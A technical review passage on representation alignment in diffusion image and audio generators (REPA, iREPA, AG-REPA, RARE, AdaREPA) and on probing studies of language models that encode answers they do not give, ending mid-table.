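Mixing reduces how much of the alignment loss depends on spatial layout. If the projection head ignores the layout and predicts the average vector for every patch, its cosine similarity to the targets is 0.71 before mixing and 0.87 afterwards. Learning where the bird is can therefore improve the similarity by at most 0.29 before mixing, but only 0.13 afterwards. The generator gets a weaker training signal about layout even though the teacher's features still contain that information.

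The accuracies of 70.7% and 78.5% come from probes on DINOv2's features, without and with the added token. Singh and Leng's group report no probe accuracy for the layers of the generators they trained on these targets. Those layers may well have become better at encoding the class, as the teacher's features did. If so, this would be a second example of a generator with higher probe accuracy and worse images. Without that measurement, the result shows only that a teacher with higher probe accuracy produced a worse generator.

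The experiment also doesn't prove that class information is harmful, because mixing adds class information and reduces the contrast between patches at the same time. A useful control would add one fixed vector to every patch of every image, which would reduce the contrast without adding class information. If FID worsened by the same six points, the loss of contrast would explain the whole effect. If it worsened by more, the class information in the real token must have been helping.

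*Supply the Global, Supervise the Local* (2026) separates the two parts in the loss instead. It splits both the projected hidden states and the teacher's features into an average over the patches and each patch's deviation from that average:

$$h^{[n]} = \bar h + \tilde h^{[n]}, \qquad y^{[n]} = \bar y + \tilde y^{[n]}$$

One set of generators matches only the averages, and another matches only the deviations. Some of them also receive a global token, an input vector with information about the whole image. The table shows the improvement in FID over a generator without alignment.

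| Part of the features aligned | Without the global token | With the global token |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the patches | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Deviations from the average | 20.1 | 19.9 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the differences between patches, as the mixing experiment suggested. But aligning the averages alone still improved FID by 9.7, so information about the whole image is useful when the generator has no other source for it. With the token as input, the generator that aligned only the averages learned the teacher's averages better than any other model, but its FID barely changed. These generators had high FIDs, about 47 even for the better ones with the token, so it is unclear how much of the difference would remain after longer training.

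### Strengthening the spatial signal

Singh and Leng's group used their findings to make two small changes to REPA, and named the result iREPA. One is a normalisation of the teacher's features before the comparison:

$$y = \frac{x - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x]+\varepsilon}}$$

The mean and variance are computed over the patches of one image, and $\gamma$ is between 0.6 and 0.8. This subtracts most of the component that the patches share, which is roughly the opposite of mixing in the class token.

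The other change replaces REPA's projection head with a single convolution, which combines each patch with its immediate neighbours. Singh and Leng's group found that the original head blurred the contrast between patches. The table shows FIDs for a SiT-XL/2 after 100,000 steps.

| Teacher | REPA | Convolution only | Normalisation only | Both (iREPA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B | 19.1 | 18.5 | 17.7 | 17.0 |
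| DINOv3-B | 21.5 | 17.8 | 18.3 | 16.3 |
| WebSSL-1B | 26.1 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 16.7 |
| PE-Core-G | 32.4 | 25.0 | 21.7 | 18.2 |

The four teachers differ by 13.3 points with REPA but only by 1.9 with iREPA. PE-Core-G gains most, and normalisation alone accounts for three quarters of its improvement. Its features evidently already contained useful spatial information, but a large shared component masked it.

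SAM2-S has almost no shared component to remove, and iREPA improved its FID only from 25.3 to 24.5. PE-Core-G's FID was 7 points worse than SAM2-S's with REPA but is 6 points better with iREPA. The two encoders differ in many ways, but this reversal suggests that rich semantic features help once the patches are distinct enough. Singh and Leng's group conclude that spatial structure "and not global information" makes alignment effective. Their results seem to support the weaker claim that a lack of contrast between patches can cancel the advantage of a semantically stronger teacher.

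These gains also shrink with training. After 400,000 steps, iREPA lowered FID from 7.76 to 7.52 with DINOv2-B and from 10.4 to 7.8 with PE-Core-G. With guidance, FID fell from 1.98 to 1.93 with DINOv2-B and from 2.44 to 1.93 with PE-Core-G. For a generator that already uses a good teacher, iREPA mainly saves training time.

In the SiT-B/2 after 400,000 steps, iREPA improved FID for all 16 listed teachers but made sFID worse for 15 of them, mostly by 0.1 to 0.3. In the larger SiT-L/2, sFID hardly changed. Because sFID is more sensitive to layout than FID, it should have improved too if better layout explains the improvement in FID. It may be too crude to detect the improvement in layout, or the stronger spatial signal may help in some way other than a better arrangement of the image.

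Xu and colleagues argue that patch-by-patch matching cannot fully convey spatial structure, so they designed sREPA. *Coevolving Representations in Joint Image-Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes generators that produce an image together with a compressed version of a teacher's features. Learning the compression along with the generator gave higher spatial scores and better images than using a fixed compression. The paper offers the higher scores as a potential explanation for the better images, but learning the compression also changes other properties of the features.

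All six networks in Yu and colleagues' depth comparison had the same teacher, so the teacher's spatial structure cannot by itself explain the depth result. To contribute to it, the structure would have to reach the generator less well when alignment is deeper. *What Matters for Representation Alignment* reports one small relevant test, in which sFID worsened as alignment moved from layer 4 to layers 6 and 8 in a SiT-B/2 trained for 100,000 steps with DINOv3-B as the teacher.

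| Method | sFID, layer 4 | sFID, layer 6 | sFID, layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPA | 6.83 | 7.00 | 7.35 |
| iREPA | 6.61 | 6.90 | 7.19 |

iREPA improved sFID at every depth, but the deterioration from layer 4 to layer 8 was about as large as with REPA (0.58 against 0.52). A stronger spatial signal evidently does not remove the cost of deep alignment. With one run per setting this is thin evidence, but it suggests that depth and spatial structure affect the generator in largely separate ways.

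### Pixel generators and missing detail

Two images can have the same class and nearly the same layout and still differ in texture, colour and small shapes, which teachers such as DINOv2 represent poorly. The missing detail may matter less for a SiT, whose autoencoder has already removed much of the fine detail, than for a generator that works directly on pixels.

Shin, Kim and Shim (2026), in *Representation Alignment for Just Image Transformers is not Easier than You Think*, tested alignment in JiT, a plain transformer that generates pixels without an autoencoder. On 32×32 images, REPA improved FID. On 256×256 images, it helped early in training but hurt later. After 200 passes over the data, FID was 5.14 with REPA and 4.37 without it.

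They attribute the difference to the amount of information in the images. An image has 64 times as many numbers at 256×256 as at 32×32, while the teacher's features stay compact. Many visibly different images therefore have nearly the same target at the higher resolution. If alignment pushes their hidden states together, the later layers have to produce different details from almost the same input.

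To test this, Shin's group ranked the images of each class by how close the teacher's features were to the class average. In 100 classes, they took the 100 closest images and the 100 most distant ones. The closest images had similar composition and differed mainly in detail. They added noise to both sets, had the generators restore the images and computed FID for each set. Compared with plain JiT, JiT with REPA did worse on the closest images, whose alignment targets were nearly identical, but better on the most distant ones, whose targets were distinct.

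The proposed method, PixelREPA, replaces the projection head with two transformer layers and hides a random 20% of the patches from them. This lowered the FID after 200 passes through the training data to 4.00. With no patches hidden, the FID was 4.68, still worse than plain JiT, and with 30% hidden it was 4.38, no better than plain JiT. The improvement over plain JiT therefore depends on hiding a fairly precise share of the patches.

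Shin, Kim and Shim show that alignment can make images worse, as measured by FID and Inception Score. Because they don't report probe accuracy, their experiments don't show whether the class also becomes easier to decode when this happens.

Later results make the harm look less general. *RouteREPA* (Tan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained the same JiT-B/16 at 256×256 and measured FID without guidance. REPA improved it from 42.0 to 35.1 after 100 passes and from 32.2 to 27.5 after 200. Shin's group measured FID with guidance, which usually makes images less varied and could worsen an existing loss of diversity. The weight on the alignment loss may also have differed, since Tan's group used 0.05 and PixelREPA uses 0.1.

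Another pixel generator depends heavily on alignment. In *PixelDiT* (2025), removing REPA at 256×256 worsened FID from 2.36 to 6.58 after 80 passes and from 1.97 to 4.33 after 160. The review *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reasonably concludes that patch-by-patch alignment does not always transfer from latents to pixels. Whether it does probably depends partly on the architecture, guidance and the weight of the loss.

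Tan and colleagues also tested whether alignment removes detail. They froze JiT networks trained with and without REPA, then trained decoders to reconstruct the image from the networks' hidden states. Alignment made the reconstructions consistently worse. They found no comparable loss in a version of JiT that works on latents. Generators like SiT also work on latents, so this result is some evidence against the idea that their aligned layer loses detail, although the test applied alignment at the usual early depth.

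REPA still improved JiT's FID in those experiments, even though reconstruction was harder. But reconstruction and alignment seem to compete for the same features. RouteREPA learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each coordinate of the hidden state, passes that share of the coordinate to the later layers, and uses the rest for alignment. At layer 4, this lowered FID from 27.5 to 24.2. It also lowered FID from 24.4 to 21.9 in a SiT-B/2, so some competition may exist in latent generators too.

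### Teacher features as the generator's latents

Spatial structure predicts FID well when the teacher's features are an alignment target, but not in every use of those features. In a representation autoencoder (RAE), a pretrained encoder replaces the usual image autoencoder. The generator produces the encoder's features, and a separate decoder turns them into pixels. Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison of 27 encoders, both as alignment targets and in RAEs, in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*. They trained each generator for 20 passes over the data. Their table again omits the signs of the correlations with FID.

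| Use of the encoder's features | Probe accuracy | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment target (REPA) | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| Latents (RAE) | 0.81 | 0.13 |

Higher accuracy was associated with worse images in the first row but strongly associated with better ones in the second. When the same features served as both latents and target, neither property alone predicted FID well, but their average had a correlation of 0.83 with it.

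Spatial structure may still matter to an RAE among encoders with similar accuracy, despite the low value for LDS in the second row. WebSSL-1B and DINOv2-B have almost the same accuracy in this study, 84.1% and 83.9%, but their LDS scores are 0.18 and 0.41, and as latents they gave FIDs of 8.60 and 3.75. This is only one pair, so it cannot overturn a correlation over 27 encoders. These accuracies are not comparable with those in the earlier comparison, where WebSSL-1B had 76.0% and DINOv2-B had 71.7%.

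Singh and Zheng's group also probed the generator's own layers, which most of the comparisons above did not do. When DINOv2-B supplied both the latents and the alignment target, adding REPA barely changed how accurately a linear probe could decode the class from the generator's best layer, but the similarities between patches became more clearly structured. Image quality, measured by FID, improved for every encoder they tried.

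## Which layers hold information and which ones shape the output

Class information is easiest to read from the later layers of an unaligned SiT, but aligning those layers helps less than aligning earlier ones. Perhaps the layers most similar to the teacher are not the ones where alignment helps most. Two 2026 studies, one of a sound generator and the other of an image generator, tested this by measuring the information in a network separately from how much alignment improves its output. Both found that similarity to the teacher is a poor guide to where alignment helps, but they disagree about ablation, which removes a layer and measures the effect on the output.

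### Similarity and ablation scores in a sound generator

In *AG-REPA*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 24-layer diffusion transformer to generate speech and other sounds. A language model first turns the text into discrete tokens. The transformer generates a spectrogram from these tokens by predicting a velocity, much as SiT does for images, and a separate network converts the spectrogram into a waveform. The two teachers are Whisper, a speech recogniser, and BEATs, an encoder for general audio.

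To measure what a layer contains, Zhang's group average its hidden states over time and normalise the result, which gives one vector $\bar h_l$ per sound clip. A projection head $P$ maps this vector into the teacher's feature space. The similarity score of layer $l$ is then

$$S_l = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\cos\big(P(\bar h_l),\,T(x)\big)\big]$$

where $T(x)$ is the teacher's vector for clip $x$. They trained the head only on the token embeddings that enter the first layer. They then froze it and used it for every layer, with one head for each teacher.

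Their second score measures how much the output depends on a layer. Gate ablation deletes the update that layer $k$ adds to the residual stream and leaves all the other layers in place. If $v$ is the velocity that the full network predicts and $v^{\setminus k}$ the velocity without layer $k$, the score is

$$A_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|v^{\setminus k}-v\|}{\|v\|+\varepsilon}\right]$$

with a tiny $\varepsilon$ to avoid division by zero. A score of 0.19 means that deleting the layer moves the predicted velocity by about 19% of its length.

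For each score, the table ranks the top three layers in two versions of the model. The second version also receives tokens derived from BEATs.

| Score | Ordinary tokens | With BEATs tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to Whisper | 24, 18, 17 | 23, 22, 24 |
| Similarity to BEATs | 20, 21, 19 | 14, 13, 15 |
| Ablation effect on speech | 1, 9, 5 | 1, 2, 7 |
| Ablation effect on other sounds | 1, 21, 9 | 1, 7, 2 |

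Similarity to Whisper peaks between layers 17 and 24, but ablation has the largest effect at layer 1, where scores range from 0.14 to 0.19, about twice those of the next-highest layer. Zhang's group call this separation the "store-contribute dissociation". The separation is incomplete because, in the first version, layer 21 ranks second both for similarity to BEATs and for ablation effect on other sounds. The group therefore do not claim that all deep layers are inactive.

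### Aligning the layers with the highest scores

The next experiment compares the sound generated when different sets of layers are aligned. The main measure is the Fréchet audio distance (FAD), which applies the idea of FID to features from an audio network; lower is better. All versions, including the baseline, keep an alignment loss on the token embeddings at the input, so the comparison shows only what alignment inside the network adds. The figures are averages over three training runs of the model with BEATs tokens, measured at 500,000 steps.

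| Aligned layers | Speech FAD | FAD for other sounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.84 | 3.45 |
| 20, 21, 22 | 1.79 | 3.39 |
| 5, 14, 19 (random) | 1.75 | 3.32 |
| 12 | 1.72 | 3.28 |
| 22, 23, 24 (highest similarity to Whisper) | 1.68 | 3.21 |
| 4 | 1.65 | 3.12 |
| 8 | 1.58 | 3.05 |
| 4, 8, 12 | 1.45 | 2.88 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.36 | 2.68 |
| 1, 2, 7 (highest ablation scores) | 1.29 | 2.56 |

Layer 8 was the best single layer to align, as in the original REPA comparison with a 24-layer image generator. Three layers can do better than one, so the fairest comparison is between sets of three, where the early layers gave clearly better results. The number of layers matters less than their position, since aligning only the two layers with the highest ablation scores gave a speech FAD of 1.31, better than aligning layers 4, 8 and 12 together.

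Deep alignment helped only a little. Aligning layers 20 to 22 lowered speech FAD by 0.05 and aligning layers 22 to 24 lowered it by 0.16, compared with 0.55 for the selected layers. These two results differ by 0.11 even though both sets include layer 22, so the exact benefit of deep alignment is uncertain. Part of the difference between early and deep alignment is speed. Speech FAD reached 1.5 after 220,000 steps with the selected layers and after 720,000 steps with the layers most similar to Whisper.

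*ControlFoley* (2026) reports the same order in a generator that adds sound to video, where aligning a shallow layer worked better overall than aligning a deep one. The unaligned model had the highest audio Inception Score, 22.47, but its sound matched the video and text less well, so even shallow alignment gave up some audio quality for a closer match.

In *AG-REPA*, the weight of each selected layer's loss is proportional to its ablation score:

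$$\lambda_k = \frac{A_k}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal S}A_j}$$

Here $\mathcal S$ is the set of selected layers. With speech scores of 0.192, 0.109 and 0.085, layers 1, 2 and 7 would have weights of about 0.50, 0.28 and 0.22. Equal weights gave a speech FAD of 1.32 instead of 1.29, so most of the gain came from the choice of layers. A much simpler score, the size of the velocity loss's gradient at each layer, did nearly as well. Its top three layers were 1, 2 and 4, which gave a speech FAD of 1.35.

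In this model, always aligning the first three layers would have produced 87% of the benefit without any ablation. The results on three other speech generators support the ablation score more strongly, because the first three layers were a much worse choice in those models.

| Generator | No added alignment | Layers 1 to 3 | Layers with the highest ablation scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS | 1.45 | 1.34 | 1.15 |
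| Voicebox | 1.20 | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| CosyVoice | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

### What the two scores can miss

The similarity score depends on a head that was not trained on the layers it measures. If the head reads the teacher's feature from the first coordinate of its input, a layer that holds the same feature in its second coordinate scores zero, although a probe trained on that layer would recover the feature perfectly. Zhang and colleagues chose a shared head because separately trained heads might fit some layers better than others and make the scores hard to compare. However, in *Where Should a Diffusion Transformer Meet Its Teacher?*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator while moving the alignment loss between layers, and reached an FID of 46.9 with a separate head for each layer and a worse 51.1 with a shared one, so different layers evidently need different maps to the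 teacher's features.

This weakness does not easily explain the high similarity of layers 17 to 24, because a head trained at the input should favour layers whose coordinates resemble the input's, and those are probably the early ones. However, a low score in other layers does not show that they lack the information. Zhang's group also took these measurements during the first 5,000 training steps. When they repeated the ablation later, layer 1 still ranked first and at least two of the three selected layers stayed the same, but this check did not cover similarity.

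Ablation has a different problem. It puts the network into states that never occur in training. Consider a network whose first layer adds 10 to its input and whose second layer subtracts 10, so that the network returns its input unchanged. For an input of 2, the full network gives 2. Without the first layer it gives −8, and the ablation score is $|-8-2|/2=5$. But the first layer adds the same number to every input, so it contributes no information about any of them. The score is high because the second layer receives 2 instead of the usual 12. Replacing the first layer's update with its average, rather than deleting it, would leave the output unchanged.

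Early layers can also score highly because of their position. A change at layer 1 passes through all the later layers before it reaches the output:

$$\delta h_L \approx \Big(I+\frac{\partial r_L}{\partial h_{L-1}}\Big)\cdots\Big(I+\frac{\partial r_2}{\partial h_1}\Big)\,\delta h_1$$

If each of the 23 later layers enlarged the change by 5%, it would end up about three times its original size, whereas shrinking it by 5% at each layer would leave less than a third. The formula therefore does not guarantee that early layers matter most, as Zhang's group acknowledges, and one has to measure the effect in each network.

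In other networks, the early layers often do have the largest effect. *Importance-Aware Low-Rank Distillation of Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that image generation failed catastrophically when early blocks were missing. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (Abbes, Islah and colleagues, 2026) found that in every transformer language model tested with up to 14 billion parameters, removing a layer raised the loss most when the layer was near the input. But the pattern is not universal. *DiFuse* (2026) lists the ten blocks whose removal most changed the images generated by FLUX, which has 57 blocks. They are the first three, four around the middle and three of the last four.

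A layer with a large effect on the output is not necessarily a good place for an extra training loss. In the same transformers, Abbes and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the weights most near the output, although the models depended most on layers near the input. A layer may also make the output worse. When *Calibri* (2026) deleted single blocks of a diffusion transformer, the resulting images occasionally received higher scores from a model that predicts human preferences. The *AG-REPA* score counts any change in the velocity, whether it improves or worsens the prediction.

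### What each teacher layer adds

For images, Wang and colleagues developed RARE to find which of the teacher's layers contains information that the generator has not learned by itself. Direct comparison cannot identify that layer, because most of the information in a deep teacher layer is already present in the layers below it.

They therefore isolate what each layer adds, which they call its increment. They take layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 of DINOv2-B, reduce each to 128 uncorrelated numbers per patch, and fit a linear map $B_i$ that predicts layer $i$ from the layer before it in this list. Apart from some rescaling, the increment is the part that this prediction misses:

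$$\Delta T_i = \tilde T_i - \tilde T_{i^-}B_i$$

Here $\tilde T_i$ is the reduced layer and $i^-$ is its predecessor. For layer 3, the predecessor is the teacher's patch embedding.

Suppose one teacher layer contains a single number $a$ and the next contains $2a+b$, where $a$ and $b$ are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. The first layer predicts $2a$, so the increment is the remaining $b$. A generator that has learned only $a$ would seem to have learned most of the teacher's information if it were judged on the whole second layer, because it can account for four fifths of that layer's variance, but it can account for none of the increment.

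A linear map $Q$ then tries to predict the increment from the hidden state $h_j$ of generator layer $j$, separately for each patch. Wang's group fit this map on one set of images and test it on another. The held-out $R^2$ compares its errors with those of always predicting the average increment:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum\|\Delta T_i - Q(h_j)\|^2}{\sum\|\Delta T_i-\overline{\Delta T_i}\|^2}$$

A value of 1 means perfect recovery, and a value near 0 means the map does no better than predicting the average. Like linear-probe accuracy, the score measures linear decodability, but of the teacher's features instead of the class.

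In an unaligned SiT-B/2, the best $R^2$ for the increment of the teacher's layer 3 stayed near 0.2 through 400,000 steps. It stayed below 0.05 for the increments of layers 9 and 12, even though it reached 0.18 for the full representation at layer 12. At least in training runs of this length, a generator evidently learns the content of the teacher's shallow layers on its own, but very little of what the deepest layers add.

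The recoverability gap turns $R^2$ into a measure of what is missing:

$$N = 1-\frac{R^2}{R^2_*}$$

$R^2_*$ is the highest $R^2$ across all teacher layers, generator layers and noise levels. Dividing by it makes sense because even the easiest increment has an $R^2$ far below 1. But the result depends heavily on using the same $R^2_*$ for every teacher layer, as these invented values show.

| | Shallow teacher layer | Deep teacher layer |
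|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ at the chosen generator layer | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Highest $R^2$ of that teacher layer anywhere | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| Gap with a shared $R^2_*$ of 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Gap with each layer's own highest $R^2$ | 0.50 | 0.20 |

With its own maximum as the yardstick, the deep layer seems almost fully learned, although the generator encodes practically none of it.

### Fourteen short runs

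To find out which measurements predict the benefit of alignment, Wang and colleagues trained one SiT-B/2 without alignment for 10,000 steps, then continued from it in 14 separate runs of 50,000 steps each. Each run aligned one generator layer with one target from the teacher. Half of the runs used targets from teacher layer 3, and the rest used the increments of layers 6, 9 and 12. They measured the benefit of each run as its improvement in FID, computed from 10,000 images, over continued training without alignment.

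They then ranked the runs by this benefit and by several measurements of the unaligned generator, taken at three points in training. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the benefit and each measurement. Gradient agreement is the cosine between the velocity and alignment gradients, as in HASTE.

| Measurement | 10,000 steps | 30,000 steps | 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverability gap | +0.86 | +0.90 | +0.92 |
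| CKA with the target | −0.81 | −0.84 | −0.85 |
| Linear-probe accuracy of the generator layer | −0.40 | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| Ablation effect of the generator layer | +0.31 | +0.31 | +0.43 |
| Gradient agreement | −0.91 | −0.93 | −0.49 |

Alignment helped less the more a generator layer already resembled its target. Probe accuracy had no stable relation to the benefit. Neither did ablation under the standard used by Wang's group, which requires the 95% interval to exclude zero at all three points. However, with 14 runs, a rank correlation must reach about 0.54 to be distinguishable from chance. The ablation correlations are all positive and consistent with a modest real relation.

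The gap's strong correlation comes mainly from differences between teacher layers. At generator layer 6, the results were as follows.

| Teacher layer | Recoverability gap | Improvement in FID |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 14.4 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 22.7 |
| 12 | 0.95 | 21.3 |

The rule "choose a deep teacher layer" would rank these four runs in the same order as the gap does. Wang's group object that the gap also ranked the seven runs within teacher layer 3 quite well, with a correlation of +0.86. The objection is fair, but the correlation's 95% interval runs from 0.32 to 1, and in three of the seven runs the group changed the form of the target or the projection head.

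The shared normalisation matters just as much in the real data as in the invented example. Dividing each teacher layer's $R^2$ by its own maximum instead changed the correlation from +0.92 to −0.39. There is a sound reason to share the maximum, but doing so means the gap mostly measures how low $R^2$ is. The successful rule is therefore to align with the target that a linear map recovers worst. Taken literally, this rule would recommend random noise, since no generator could predict it. RARE guards against that by excluding any teacher layer whose best $R^2$ is below 0.02, and the gap can be useful only among targets that are worth learning.

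Results with other teachers, outside the 14 runs, offer some support. The largest gap was 0.96 for DINOv2, 0.95 for SigLIP and 0.82 for MAE, and RARE improved FID by 25.9, 22.7 and 18.8 respectively. As expected, FID improved more for teachers with a larger gap, although three teachers can easily fall into this order by chance.

The gap cannot be used to choose which generator layer to align. For teacher layer 12, it varied by less than 0.02 across the generator, but aligning generator layers 2, 6 and 10 improved FID by 9.1, 21.3 and 10.9 respectively. This weakens one possible explanation of the original depth result, that deep layers gain little because they already contain the teacher's features. In these runs, layer 10 lacked the increment of teacher layer 12 almost as completely as layer 6 did, but aligning it improved FID by only about half as much.

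### When RARE stops aligning

RARE fixes the teacher layer before alignment begins and places the loss at the same generator layer as REPA. On ImageNet, selecting the teacher layer by the gap gives layer 12 of DINOv2, which REPA already uses, so the choice of layer can't explain any improvement over REPA there. Much of the improvement comes from the release schedule, which sets when to remove the loss.

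During training, RARE tracks how far each patch $k$ still is from its target:

$$\eta_k = \tfrac12(1-\cos_k)$$

Patches with a larger residual $\eta_k$ get a larger weight in the loss. If two patches have cosines of 0.6 and 0.2, their residuals are 0.2 and 0.4, and dividing by the mean gives weights of 0.67 and 1.33. RARE also keeps two running averages of the mean residual, a fast one $\hat g$ and a slow one $\bar g$. As long as the residual is falling, the fast average stays well below the slow one. The release begins when

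$$\frac{\bar g-\hat g}{\bar g}<0.02$$

If the slow average is 0.30 and the fast one is 0.27, they differ by 10% and alignment continues. If they are 0.250 and 0.246, they differ by 1.6%, and RARE starts reducing the weight of the alignment loss along a cosine curve that reaches zero 50,000 steps later. For the SiT-B/2, this reduction began at step 104,000, and the model trained without alignment from step 154,000. Even if the residual never levels off, the alignment loss ends by step 250,000.

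The table shows the effect of the schedule on a SiT-B/2 after 400,000 steps, with alignment at generator layer 4.

| Schedule | Patch weights | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Never stopped | equal | 20.40 |
| Stopped at 250,000 steps | equal | 18.83 |
| Reduced between 200,000 and 250,000 steps | by residual | 17.85 |
| Released when the residual levels off (RARE) | by residual | 18.02 |

Stopping lowered FID by 1.6 here and by 1.5 in a second pair of runs with alignment at layer 6. Wang and colleagues treat differences below about 1.5 as indicating only the direction of an effect, because each setting has a single run. The benefit of stopping is at that limit, and the advantages of the patch weights and of RARE over HASTE (FID 18.99 in the same comparison) are below it. The measured release ended up no better than a fixed schedule, but it needed fewer steps with alignment.

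Wang's group also tracked the gap in the run that aligned layer 6 and stopped alignment at 250,000 steps. Without alignment, the gap for teacher layer 12 was 0.92. Alignment reduced it to 0.44 by step 200,000, but it rose to 0.64 by step 400,000. The generator had lost part of what it learned from the teacher, yet its final FID of 19.3 was still better than the 20.9 of the run with permanent alignment. The generator therefore did not need to retain as much as possible of the teacher's features to produce the best images.

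### Why the studies disagree about ablation

Choosing layers by ablation score worked best in every sound generator that Zhang's group tested, but the scores did not reliably predict the benefit in the 14 image runs. *AG-REPA* scores a layer by how much removing it changes the velocity, whereas the image study scores it by how much removing it increases the loss. A layer whose removal changes the velocity without making it less accurate would rank high in *AG-REPA* and low in the image study.

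More importantly, the studies use the score to predict different choices. *AG-REPA* keeps the teacher's features fixed and chooses among the generator's layers. In the 14 runs, the largest differences come from the choice of teacher layer, which the generator layer's ablation score cannot reflect. For example, the four runs in the table that use generator layer 6 all have the same ablation score, but their benefits range from 3.4 to 22.7. Probe accuracy has the same limitation. The comparison shows that neither measurement helps to choose a teacher layer, but it only weakly tests whether either helps to choose a generator layer.

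The relation between gradient agreement and the benefit also reverses between the two choices, which independently supports this reading. In the 14 runs, which mostly vary the target, high agreement went with a small benefit. Hu and colleagues kept the target fixed and varied the generator layer, and found that layers with higher agreement gave better images. They trained a 12-layer SiT-S/2 without alignment, saved it after 100,000 and 200,000 steps, and continued from each point for 25,000 steps with alignment at one of three layers. They had already trained each layer's projection head to match the teacher, without affecting the generator. The table gives the FIDs, again from 10,000 images.

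| Aligned layer | Continued from 100,000 steps | Continued from 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.1 | 71.3 |
| 9 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| 12 | 80.9 | 75.0 |

In both cases, gradient agreement and FID rank the three layers in the same order, but that order reverses during training. Earlier in training, aligning even the last layer worked better than aligning layer 2, but later it worked worse. Hu's group suggest that a generator first needs help forming a description of the image, which deep alignment gives to more layers, and later needs layers free from alignment to produce the detail.

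AdaREPA builds on this result. At each training step it aligns one layer, chosen at random but with higher probability for layers with high gradient agreement. In a SiT-S/2 it chose layer 9 most often at first, then layer 4 and finally layer 2. After 400,000 steps, a SiT-B/2 had an FID of 19.8 with AdaREPA, compared with 22.0 with alignment at a fixed layer. For a SiT-XL/2, AdaREPA lowered the FID from 7.8 to 7.2.

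If the best layer moves towards the input during training, run length could also contribute to the disagreement. The 14 image runs ended after 60,000 steps in total, when deeper layers may still have been the better choice, while the sound generators trained for 500,000. Run length probably isn't the whole explanation, because the early layers in *AG-REPA* were already far ahead after 220,000 steps. Hu's runs with a fixed layer also don't show a steady move towards the input. Layer 8 was slightly better than layer 4 at 50,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps, but layer 4 was about six points ahead at 100,000 and again at 400,000, with an FID of 51.8 against 58.1 at the later point.

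Deleting early layers badly damages image generators too, so the difference between sound and images may matter more for alignment than for ablation. In Hu's comparison, a SiT-S/2 aligned at layer 2 for 400,000 steps had an FID of 60.2, worse than the 51.8 for layer 4, so very early alignment does not seem to suit images. A speech generator receives tokens that already describe what to say, so its first layers can probably match Whisper's features without much computation, whereas the first layers of a SiT have to infer the image's content from noisy patches. *AG-REPA* also matches only one averaged vector per clip, a looser target than REPA's. Training a SiT with an averaged target at layers 1, 2 and 7 would show whether the target or the kind of data makes the difference.

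## Language models that encode answers they do not give

A language model's answer to a factual question is right or wrong, so researchers can compare what a probe recovers with what the model writes for each question. FID does not allow this comparison for individual images. In several studies, probes identified correct answers that the models failed to give. The size of this gap between probe and model depends a good deal on how researchers set up the comparison.

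### Comparing a probe with an answer

The usual procedure is to give the model a question $q$ with a candidate answer $a$ and record the hidden state of layer $l$ at one token. A linear classifier then learns to predict whether the answer is correct:

$$p(\text{correct}\mid q,a)=\sigma\big(w^\top h_l(q,a)+b\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. Training one such probe per layer gives a depth profile. The output measure is the share of the same questions that the model answers correctly in its own words.

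An early example is *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which tested the language model LLaMA on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each probe used the activations of a single attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer. The best probes distinguished true from false answers with about 83% accuracy, while only about 30% of the answers the model generated were true. The paper also shifted the activations of a few heads towards those typical of true statements while the model was writing. This raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a fine-tuned LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

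The probe's 83% and the model's 30% have different chance levels, so the 53-point gap between them does not measure hidden knowledge. A probe that sorts statements into true and false gets about half of them right by guessing if both kinds are equally common, while a model that writes its own answer has no such baseline. The task format also affects the scores. A classifier that judges each candidate answer correctly 83% of the time, independently of the others, would label one true and four false answers all correctly in only $0.83^5\approx 39\%$ of cases. A large part of the gap could therefore disappear if the probe and the model had the same task.

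The probe is also trained on labelled answers, which the model never receives. It can learn what is labelled correct in a particular dataset, which on TruthfulQA includes evasive answers. In an example from a post about *Inference-Time Intervention*, the reference answer is "I have no comment". The intervention can therefore raise the score without making the answers more informative, and *Inference-Time Intervention* reports a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness.

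A fair comparison tests the probe and the model's output scores on the same candidate answers, and allows both to be tuned on the same labelled data. The later studies come closer to this.

### Choosing among thirty answers

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) studied the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They first trained probes to predict whether an answer the model had written was correct. They evaluated the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

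Probe performance depended heavily on which token the hidden state came from. For the tuned Mistral on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the probe's AUC was 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.85 at the last token of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The best score computed from the model's output probabilities had an AUC of 0.75. Middle to later layers usually gave the best probes.

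The probe's AUC was already 0.76 at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. No answer existed yet, so the probe must have been predicting whether the model would get the question right. A probe that only separates easy questions from hard ones would do well on this test but would be useless for choosing between two answers to the same question.

The next experiment avoids this problem. Orgad's group sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. The table compares the accuracy of the probe's choices with that of greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, and with that of choosing the most frequent of the 30 answers.

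| Questions | Model | Greedy | Most frequent | Chosen by probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
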